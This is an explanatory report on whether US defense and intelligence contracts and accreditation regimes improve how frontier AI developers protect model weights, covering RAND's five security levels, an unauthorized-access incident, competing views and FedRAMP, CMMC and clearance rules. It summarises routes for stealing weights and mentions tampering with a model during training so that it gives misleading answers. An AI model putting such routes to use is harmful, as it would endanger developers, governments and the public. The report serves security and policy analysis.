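# Whether defense and intelligence contracts pay for the security of frontier AI developers

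## What securing model weights means and how the government buys AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2025, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September of that year) and the US intelligence agencies have bought AI systems from a handful of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta all once banned military applications but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

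These sales bring developers money. They also bring security inspections, because an agency has to approve a system before its staff may use it. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal from the same companies, and the asset most worth stealing is the model weights. It is an open question how much the money and the inspections help protect the weights.

### Weights, and what a thief gets

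Model weights are the numbers that training produces. A large language model is a fairly small program that combines its input with a very large number of weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture, to compute each next piece of text. The model's capability comes almost entirely from the weights. They fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and without the developer knowing.

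The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND after interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It concentrates on weights because a thief who steals them avoids the expense of training, which takes huge amounts of computing, data and research. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Newer models have long since overtaken these, but training a model still costs far more than running a stolen one.

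Stealing a model's weights does not give a thief the know-how for building the next model. That know-how sits in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes, and some of it can leak in one short conversation. Stolen weights also become outdated, but if the model has dangerous skills, they may still be enough to cause harm. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anyone with a copy of Astra's weights would have that skill without OpenAI's restrictions on it.

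An incident at Anthropic shows how stealing weights differs from getting unauthorized use of a model. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's disclosures, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them roughly two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still running on servers it controlled. Nobody had taken the weights, and Anthropic could not have cut off access to a stolen copy. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

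Possible thieves range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of major states. The RAND team listed 38 ways to get at model weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product and armed break-ins. A $180 cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts disagreed about much of the list, especially what the best-equipped states can do, but agreed about the danger from insiders.

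### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attacker a system at each level should be able to stop. The study lists minimum measures for each level.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
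| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip processes it |
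| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who has access |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has every control from the lower levels. Higher levels rely less on trust. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. SL3 covers them and adds a second independent layer of defense in case an attacker gets through the first. SL4 calls for four layers and relies on hardware instead of software for protection at the critical points. SL5 calls for eight layers.

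The same state can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but it gives SL5 targets higher priority. SL4 covers operations that the attacker's institution can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers operations against the handful of targets to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for an SL5 system this claim need only be plausible.

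In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL5 specification is still being written, and the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in May.

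RAND's lists include several government security standards. SL3 includes the federal rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified data (NIST SP 800-171) and, in future, the top tier of CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme for checking that contractors follow such rules. SL4 includes the High standard of FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for civilian agencies. SL5 requires protection equivalent to the government's requirements for its most closely held secrets. Each is one entry on a long list, so a developer could fully meet FedRAMP High and still be well short of SL4.

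### Where developers stand now

Estimates of the developers' current security level come mostly from outsiders reading what the companies publish. The highest recent estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier developers at broadly SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, a rule that machines may run only pre-approved programs. Anthropic also caps how much data can leave its network, but it does this through network settings, and SL4 would call for a cap in hardware.

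Anthropic describes its own security a little more modestly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company scopes its protections to criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who have chains of software flaws that nobody else has found. The company adds that no frontier developer meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers. "Broadly SL3" looks about right for Anthropic, and perhaps slightly generous, since SL3 is meant to cover insiders as well as criminals.

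The evidence on the other companies is thinner. An earlier blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports Google DeepMind's claim to have SL2 security and finds it credible. The post guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, because OpenAI had not said which kinds of attackers it thought it could stop. xAI claimed that its standards would keep motivated thieves from its critical model information. The companies may have improved since then. In August 2026 OpenAI announced further steps against the theft of Astra, particularly around the encryption of its weights, according to the trade site SiliconANGLE. Still, public documents do not show whether some of these companies can stop only opportunists (SL2) or also a determined criminal gang (SL3).

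Developers' plans for improving security vary in detail. Anthropic's public safety roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, sets July 2027 as the target for achieving most of a list of security improvements. In May the company doubted that isolated networks, the core of SL5, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. It had put little of that effort into physical security. Google DeepMind plans for nothing above SL4, and reserves SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, according to the same blog post.

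No developer claims it can keep its weights from a major state that makes stealing them a priority. Those states are also the adversaries the Defense Department and intelligence agencies worry about most.

### Three ways the government gets a model

An agency can get a frontier model in three ways, which differ most in who runs the machines that store the weights.

The simplest way for the government to buy AI is to contract with the developer itself. For prototypes, the Defense Department can use an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, as it did for its 2025 awards to frontier developers. The developer then provides the model as a service and is responsible for the systems behind it. It may serve the agency from its ordinary systems or from an enclave, a separate and more strongly protected environment for government work.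 However, developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the developer may not run all of those systems itself. In the August 2026 disclosures, Anthropic said that one reason theft is getting harder to prevent is that its computing is spread across providers with uneven security maturity.

An agency can also buy a model through an intermediary. Agencies already hold large contracts with cloud providers, which can offer a developer's model inside the data centers they reserve for government customers. The cloud provider runs the hardware and may already hold the government's security approval for that environment. An integrator, a contractor that assembles software from several suppliers into one system, can similarly build the model into a larger product. The developer may never sign a contract with the agency, and another company does most of the work of securing the place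 where the model runs.

The last possibility is to install a copy of the model on a machine that the government owns or controls, perhaps one with no internet connection. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, in which "a separate organization runs the model independently." Government staff or their contractors operate the hardware, and the weights have left the developer's custody. The copy's protection then depends on the government's security.

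RAND thinks a model needs protection in five settings: training, the research environment, the company's internal use of its models, the public service that ordinary customers reach over the internet, and on-premises deployment. Government purchases concern the places where the government's model runs. A developer's core weights, the master copy it keeps in its own research and production systems, are mostly in settings that an agency never uses.

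### Why developers may spend too little on security

Companies have plenty of reason to guard models that cost so much to make, but Nevo argues in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that they will still guard them too lightly because the public bears most of the damage from a theft. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or design weapons, the developer bears only a small part of the damage but pays the whole cost of preventing the theft. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, which does not reduce the company's profits at all in peacetime. He adds that a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. OpenAI reports that raising security in the environments where it trains and tests models has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

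Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the competitive problem. It recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic declines to commit to that standard alone, arguing that if careful developers held back while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found the same reasoning behind security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose overseers had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They also warn that overly strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. Nobody has measured the size of any security shortfall in AI, but if there is one, an outside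 payer with an interest in the result could help to fill it, and the Defense Department is an obvious candidate.

### Who pays, and how far the protection reaches

People who discuss defense contracts as a remedy tend to conflate who pays for security with how much of the company it protects. An agency might fund security work as part of a contract, or the developer might pay for all of it to qualify for government business, hoping to earn the money back later. Accreditation, the government's formal decision that a system is secure enough for a stated use, applies to a particular system, which may be the company's whole infrastructure or one small enclave.

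Whether a contract pays for security is a separate question from whether it improves the protection of the core weights. The government could pay the full cost of a highly secure enclave while the core weights stayed as exposed as before. A developer could also receive nothing for security but adopt the stricter controls throughout the company to avoid running two sets. The contract would then have improved the protection of the core weights without paying for it. Mitch and colleagues also point out that a scheme that authorizes developers for federal use has limited reach, because it binds only those that choose to sell to the government.

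The reach of security requirements matters because weights are easy to duplicate, and every copy is as good as the original. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as one way for an attacker to get in, and warns that such copies can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. If a developer keeps one copy of a model in a government enclave at SL4 and another on its research servers at SL2, a thief will target the research servers.

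## Five views of what defense contracts do for a developer's security

People who write about AI security disagree about whether a defense contract helps secure a developer's research servers. Most discuss the developer's own security only in passing, in work on subjects such as procurement law or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and in places one has to infer the view from what agencies and companies do. The five views are that security spreads from the government's system to the whole company; that it stops at the government's system; that government use makes the developer less secure; that contracts can protect the core weights if the terms name those weights; and that only a dedicated public program can protect them.

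### Security spreads through the company

A developer has to meet the government's requirements to win its contracts, so it hires security staff, buys tools and writes procedures. The hopeful view is that these also improve security in the rest of the company and make the core weights safer. Engineers who have learned to run a locked-down environment also work on ordinary systems, and the company may apply the stricter rules everywhere to avoid running two sets.

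Part of the case comes from Mitch and colleagues, who studied how security regimes change what companies spend. Complying with a voluntary regime makes a company eligible for government contracts, which helps to justify the cost, and the threat of losing that eligibility gives it a reason to maintain its controls. Common rules also reduce the competitive pressure to underspend on security, because a company risks less by spending if it trusts that its rivals have to meet the same standard. That could work well in AI, where the government buys from so few companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If all four had to meet the same demanding terms, none would fall behind the others by complying.

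Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients about new defense rules for AI, comes closest to stating this view in writing. Because the Pentagon buys so much, the firm expects its contract terms to significantly affect AI security standards in the general market, and thinks they may help set de facto standards well outside national security. This prediction is about rules spreading from one company to another, which would not necessarily protect the core weights, since a company could apply an industry standard to the products it sells but not to its research systems.

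The contracts themselves offer some support. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under an information-sharing clause in all four July 2025 agreements, the companies may receive briefings on "DoD operational missions and threats." The companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which staff play through an imagined crisis with Pentagon officials. A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI to place engineers inside the military to help staff use its system. People who work that closely with a military organization see how it guards secrets, and may bring some of its habits back to their company.

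That last step is a weak inference. The threats in those briefings could be missiles as easily as hackers, and The Intercept reported no clause about the security of the developers' own systems. OpenAI's comment on the contracts covered limits on use, such as its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. The other three companies did not comment. So the belief that security spreads *inside* a developer rests here on conduct and on general reasoning about companies.

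Of the security benefits of a defense contract, information about attackers is the most likely to spread to the rest of the company. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz of a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), sees the memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage over companies whose technology the government cannot build itself. The government offers them lucrative contracts along with joint security research, threat intelligence, and help against distillation, in which a rival trains a copycat model on another model's outputs. A warning that a foreign hacking group is exploiting a certain flaw helps a company defend its research servers as much as its government enclave.

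Defense contractors can also get practical help. Mitch and colleagues mention that red teams (experts who simulate attacks to find weaknesses) from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already serve them for free. But a red team that comes because of a contract may look only at the systems the contract concerns.

Mitch and colleagues also warn that when the government writes the rules and companies bear the cost, companies may fall into a "checklist mentality" and do the minimum. A developer that sees accreditation as a hurdle will want to put the smallest possible system through it.

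### Protection stops at the government's system

A developer that does this has met the government's request to secure a system. On this second view, contracts work as designed and protect the government's data and its copy of the model, but they do not change how well the core weights are protected.

The main observation, which Mitch and colleagues make in a footnote, is that developers can serve agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. They do not build a theory on this, but another part of their work helps explain why one might expect it.

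The nuclear and chemical rules that Mitch and colleagues studied make up for firms' tendency to spend too little. The rules for government cloud services and for contractors that hold classified information exist because the government wanted to put its own information on other people's computers and needed to know it would be safe there. Mitch and colleagues describe these rules as protective mechanisms that let the government extend its operations into the private sector, not as corrections of a market failure.

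The theft of model weights looks much more like the nuclear case, since most of the damage falls on the public. But a developer that sells to the Defense Department enters the regime that protects government information. An accreditor can protect that information without asking where the master copy of the model is stored or who can read it.

The government has its own reason to look beyond its systems. Someone who tampers with a model during training can make it give false or misleading answers, and guarding the government's system won't remove that flaw from the model. Mitch and colleagues worry about this in models that support military operations or analyze Top Secret intelligence. An agency that took the danger seriously would have to examine the places where the developer trains and stores its models. Some of the controls that keep an intruder from altering weights would also keep one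 from copying them. The view that protection stops at the government's system is therefore a claim about how agencies buy now, and it doesn't imply that they have to buy that way.

### Government use adds risk

Government use may also put a developer's model at greater risk. The simplest reason is that running the model on a classified network creates another copy of the weights, with its own administrators, maintenance and update channel.

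Military use could also make a developer a higher-priority target for a foreign state, raising the threat it faces from the level SL4 covers to the level SL5 covers. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model used to plan military operations could study how it behaves and look for inputs that mislead it. Foreign services would also have more reason to recruit company engineers who work alongside military units.

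Jacob Wentz makes the fullest published case for this view in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper covers the Energy Department's national laboratories, three of which look after the nuclear arsenal. AI companies now work closely with them, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. Wentz argues that these partnerships spread sensitive data across more organizations, some with weaker security than others. As the laboratories harden their own systems, attackers have more reason to target the partners, where they could steal valuable data without breaking into a laboratory. In some shared research environments, a single intrusion might expose both a company's AI secrets and hints about nuclear work.

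His worry is mostly about data, and he was writing about laboratories rather than Pentagon contracts. Extending the argument to the Defense Department and to model weights takes some extra reasoning, but the mechanism is the same. When more organizations hold something valuable, it is only as secure as the least careful of them keeps it.

As Nguyen describes it, the June 2026 memorandum adds to the concern in two ways. It tells agencies to bring in several rival vendors quickly so that the government does not depend on one. That is sensible for the buyer, but it means more companies' models will run in government settings. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system in the field without the government's knowledge and approval. In the Mythos Preview incident, Anthropic could cut off the intruders because it controlled the servers. A developer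 that needed approval first might respond more slowly to a break-in at a government deployment. Nguyen does not draw this conclusion, and the government would presumably want to stop an intruder too.

According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, AI and safety engineering experts have also warned that commercial AI inside military systems gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit. This is a danger to the military, and it could be real even if the developer's weights remained as safe as before.

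Wentz himself gives the main counterargument. An intrusion into a company that works with nuclear laboratories might look like spying on nuclear weapons, and the United States might respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary industrial espionage. That risk could deter some attackers. But he also notes that governments often struggle to identify who is behind a cyberattack. Thieves who expect to stay hidden have less to fear, so the threat of retaliation seems more likely to deter conspicuous attacks than covert copying.

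It is hard to say how much risk government use adds. The leading developers may already be among major states' top targets, in which case a Pentagon contract would barely increase the threat they face. Extra copies of a model are a more definite problem, though how serious a problem depends on who guards them. A copy on an isolated military network could well be safer than the one on the developer's research servers.

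### Contracts can protect core weights if the terms name them

The government can require any security measure that a developer will agree to. If current contracts don't cover the security of the core weights, perhaps that is only because nobody has written the clause. Congress took a step in this direction with section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act (the yearly defense policy law), which calls for a security framework covering the AI that the Defense Department buys, including model weights. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the section as a win. One of the options that Mitch and colleagues describe has the same premise. It would make a developer's own security practices a condition of federal use.

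This route is attractive partly because agencies can put terms into contracts under existing acquisition rules, which is quicker than waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry. Defense legislation has also served wider purposes before. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on how the yearly defense act shapes AI policy, gives the example of the 2019 act, which effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

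Contract terms can also cover more than the system the government uses. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require frontier developers with defense contracts to report the theft of model weights to the Department within 72 hours. The duty would cover any model that the contractor develops, trains, hosts or provides, so it would seem to include models the Department never uses. Although the bill would not require companies to prevent theft, it shows that a clause about core weights is not very difficult to draft.

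Developers may not accept strict security terms. Mitch and colleagues point out that firms can leave a voluntary regime if it is too burdensome and they do not depend on government business, so agencies that want the best models have a reason to keep the terms light. Anthropic's loss of its contract is a rough test of how much each side needs the other, although that dispute was about use, not security. According to The Intercept, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a decision that a federal judge later overturned. Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed to put their models on classified networks. One developer gave up the business over terms it disliked and three did not, which suggests that the government has real leverage, but not over every developer.

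The government also has to want the protection enough to accept delay. Section 1513 requires the Department to weigh the benefits of security rules against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favor speed. They point to a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the June memorandum's language on accountability is mostly sound, but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

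### The job needs a public program

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if national security came to depend on SL5 tomorrow, the country would still be years away from having it. A contract can require a company to install existing security measures, but it is a poor way to get measures that nobody has invented, particularly if every developer has to fund the research separately.

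Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House, to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting methods and facilities. Full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government already has some of the necessary knowledge, but it has been reluctant to share some of its techniques for making tamper-resistant hardware. Nevo wants to start before the need is obvious, partly because he thinks attackers will adopt AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve whatever they install.

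Nevo's goal is what he calls optionality: the program would make the tools ready without forcing anyone to use them at once. Government agencies could use them on models they receive from developers, or the developers could install them. The law might later require or reward their use, or leave the choice to the companies. Nevo argues that building the tools does not in itself slow AI down, which answers the usual objection to strict security, but the objection would apply again when someone had to decide whether to turn the tools on.

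The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants the government to impose protections on the most dangerous models, which goes further than Nevo's call for the means of protection to exist. He compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and would scale the rules to the danger of the model, leaving low-risk models unregulated. Developers of high-risk models would need data centers that the government audits, staff with federal clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for making them as state secrets. Arnold would present the spending as a "strategic co-investment by the government" that strengthens the companies financially.

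Others have reached similar conclusions about the gap. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an early call for state-level protection, criticizes AI companies for measuring their security against "random tech startups." *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research, noticeably longer than Nevo's sprint. It also favors a partnership between government and industry but warns that government involvement carries its own risks.

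Another option from Mitch and colleagues is a law that sets security standards for every developer of high-risk models, whether or not it sells to the government. They rate this option highest for the security it would achieve and for the likelihood that companies would comply. It would also put the heaviest burden on the industry, because developers, rather than the government, would pay. Someone could agree with Nevo that contracts are too weak for the task and still prefer this law to his program.

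### Which views fit together

Several of these views can be true at once. If protection stops at the government's system and extra copies of the model add risk, the contract leaves the model more exposed overall. Security may also spread only in part, because threat warnings and staff training easily reach the whole company while an isolated network protects only what is on it. People who disagree about whether security spreads may be thinking of different controls.

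If protection currently stops short of the core weights, naming them in contracts is a natural remedy. Mitch and colleagues observe that it does, and propose one version of the remedy. People who think security spreads by itself have less reason to want such clauses, and may see them as a burden that discourages developers from taking government work.

Contract terms and a public program can also work together if the program comes first, since no developer could honestly sign a contract that required SL5 today. Nevo leaves open how companies would come to adopt the tools, and a clause in a defense contract is one obvious way. Someone might also believe both that contracts will lift whole companies from SL2 to SL3 and that SL5 needs a national program.

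The claim that current contracts improve the protection of core weights directly contradicts the claim that they leave it unchanged. The two claims can't both be right about the same developer and the same control.

### Points of fact in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay to accept for better security. Most of the rest is about nine factual questions.

1. What accreditors look at. They may examine things that the whole company shares, such as its ownership, its hiring or its login systems, and security then has a route to the core weights. If they examine only what lies inside the authorization boundary, the line around the hardware, software and people under assessment, a developer can leave everything else alone.

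2. Whether contract money can pay for security. Some contracts may let a company charge part of its general security costs to the government, while others simply pay a price for a product and leave the company to decide what to do with the income.

3. How large the contracts are next to the cost of SL5. The ceiling of a contract, the most it may ever pay, can be far above what the government has actually committed. The case for a public program is much stronger if even the ceilings cover only a small fraction of the cost.

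4. What happens when the government pays almost nothing. A nominal price cannot fund security, but the developer may still have to meet the government's requirements at its own expense.

5. Where protection stops in practice. A government enclave may share staff, code and administrative systems with the rest of the company, or it may be almost a separate business. People who expect security to spread and people who expect it to stop at the enclave differ most sharply here.

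6. Whose trustworthiness the government checks. Personnel clearances, the government's decisions that particular people may see classified information, could reduce the insider threat to core weights. That depends on whether the cleared employees are the ones who can copy those weights.

7. How many extra copies of the weights government use creates, and who guards them. The argument that contracts add risk depends heavily on this.

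8. Whether procurement law can extend to core weights, and whether the Defense Department will use it that way. Developers would also have to accept the terms.

9. What developers would have spent anyway. They already have commercial reasons to protect their models, and ordinary business customers make security demands too. If a developer would have bought the same controls without a defense contract, the contract did not improve its security, whoever paid the bill.

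## What accreditation for defense and intelligence use requires

Whether accreditation can help protect a developer's core weights depends largely on what assessors are required to examine. FedRAMP, the Defense Department's impact levels and the intelligence agencies' directives apply to the systems that agencies use. CMMC and the facility clearance apply to the contractor's own computers, its owners and its staff. Much of the rules' technical content comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, which publishes catalogs of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords.

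### FedRAMP

A company needs authorization under FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration runs, before its cloud service can hold an agency's data. The required level is Low if a breach would do limited harm to the agency or the people it serves, Moderate if the harm would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. Low requires 156 controls, Moderate 323, and High 410.

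On the traditional route, the company writes a security plan that defines the authorization boundary and explains how the service meets each control. The company hires an independent assessor, who tests the controls and lists the weaknesses. An official at an agency that wants the service then reads the file, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and, if it is, signs an authorization. This process has often taken a year or more. Other agencies can reuse the file, although each signs its own authorization. Afterwards the company must scan for vulnerabilities every month and bring back an assessor every year, and it can lose the authorization if it neglects either.

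The FedRAMP 20x reform, which the government announced in March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork. OpenAI (2026) describes a process built on Key Security Indicators, measurable signs that a provider runs its service securely, with automated checks that continue after approval. These checks are good at catching misconfigured servers, but they will not catch an engineer who is thinking about selling a file.

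The reform has sped up authorization for AI companies, though less than planned. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chat services that federal workers would use routinely. A service needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers, and its provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, with a target of Low authorization by early November. OpenAI announced a Moderate authorization on 27 April 2026, about eight months after the priority scheme began.

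One of the priority criteria requires the provider to guarantee that whatever a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. This protects an agency whose files a model might memorize, but none of the criteria concerns theft of the model.

### Defense Department impact levels

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Department's networks, sorts cloud services by the data they may hold:

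- Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as export-controlled technical data.
- Level 5 covers CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

The Department merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels long ago. Officials also refer to level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

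Most of the extra requirements concern separation and staffing. At level 5, the provider must keep government work separate from its commercial customers' work and let only US persons administer the government work. At level 6, the service must run on dedicated infrastructure, connect to the Secret network instead of the internet, and have administrators who hold clearances.

A service needs two approvals. DISA gives the provider a provisional authorization, and the military office that wants the service then issues an authorization to operate for its own purpose. The office's authorization normally expires within three years unless the office monitors the system continuously. DISA can withdraw the provisional authorization if the provider stops meeting the requirements.

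Two recent cases suggest how long accreditation can take. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it would put a custom ChatGPT on the Department's portal for AI tools, which is open to some 3 million people. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the product, ChatGPT Mil, went live at level 5 on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions "months of security testing." xAI's Grok arrived the same day, although the Department of War had been aiming for early 2026. The delays probably include engineering and negotiation as well as testing, so the security review for ChatGPT Mil may have taken less than the nearly seven months between announcement and launch.

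### Top Secret systems and secure rooms

Intelligence agencies approve computer systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, issued by the Director of National Intelligence. The head of each agency appoints an authorizing official, who decides whether to approve a system by weighing its risks against the need for it. The security controls come from the NIST catalog, with additions for national security systems. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's assessments, so a cloud provider that has satisfied one agency should not have to start again with the next. An approval can carry conditions or an end date, and a major change to the system requires a new review.

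Directive 705 requires anyone who handles sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence open only to people admitted to a particular program, to do so in a secure room that the government has accredited. The rules set standards for walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing, and inspectors consider whether someone outside could pick up signals from the equipment inside. People must leave their phones outside. The accrediting official approves the construction plan before work starts and inspects the finished room, so a company without such a room can expect to wait many months for one. Accreditation ends if the room fails an inspection and the company does not fix the problems, or when no agency needs the room.

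A company needs a government sponsor to get a secure room accredited, and the sponsor must have classified work that requires the room. A developer could not ask the government to accredit its main weight-storage site under Directive 705 just to improve its security. It could build to the same specifications at its own expense, but the government would not inspect the site.

### CMMC and the rules behind it

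CMMC has three levels and applies to defense contractors that keep the government's sensitive unclassified information on their own systems. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards and a yearly self-assessment. At Level 2, a company must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, it either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote with well-resourced, persistent attackers in mind. Defense Department assessors check that companies meet them.

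The assessment takes weeks, but getting ready for it can take a year or more. A Level 2 or Level 3 result lasts three years, and a senior company official must state each year that the controls are still in place. A company that passes with some gaps has 180 days to close them before the result lapses. The Department has suspended the program's second phase, which was to require outside assessments for many more contracts.

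A developer can avoid most of this. CMMC exempts contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, and other transaction agreements include the CMMC clause only if the parties add it. If another contractor uses a developer's cloud service to hold CUI, that service generally needs FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent rather than CMMC.

Anthropic has taken on part of the standard anyway. It tells public-sector customers that an outside assessor has attested that Claude Enterprise meets NIST SP 800-171. The attestation is not a CMMC certificate, and it uses the third revision of the publication, while CMMC still uses the second. But it is an example of a company applying a government standard to an ordinary business product that it sells to everyone.

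### The facility clearance

A company that needs access to classified information must have a facility clearance under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles clearances for defense contractors. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company and show that the work requires classified access.

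The agency investigates the company as a whole, including who owns it, who runs it, and how much foreign investors or lenders could influence it. The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personnel clearances. If foreign influence is a concern, the company may have to accept limits on what foreign owners can see or decide, which could matter for AI developers that have raised money abroad. The review usually takes months, and ownership problems can make it take much longer.

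Once cleared, the company has to run an insider threat program, train its cleared staff, report suspicious contacts and inspect itself every year. Government reviewers also visit periodically. The clearance ends if the company commits serious violations or no longer has classified work. This regime comes closest to examining the developer itself, but its detailed rules on storage and monitoring apply to classified material and the systems that hold it.

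### How Claude reached the Secret network

Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks before the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and how it got there shows which party does which job in accreditation. The companies have published few dates for the steps, so this account follows the order in the rules.

1. Anthropic trains the model and sells it commercially. No accreditor takes part.
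2. Anthropic supplies the model to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers it through Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers. AWS runs the servers.
3. AWS takes Bedrock through assessment for GovCloud, the part of its cloud that it reserves for government work. FedScoop reported that Amazon received the authorizations that let agencies use Claude there, at FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5.
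4. Cleared AWS staff bring the model into the company's Secret region, which has no connection to the internet. They have to check the files on the way in, and do it again for each new version.
5. DISA reviews the service in the Secret region and grants a provisional authorization at level 6. Anthropic lists Claude as available there through Bedrock.
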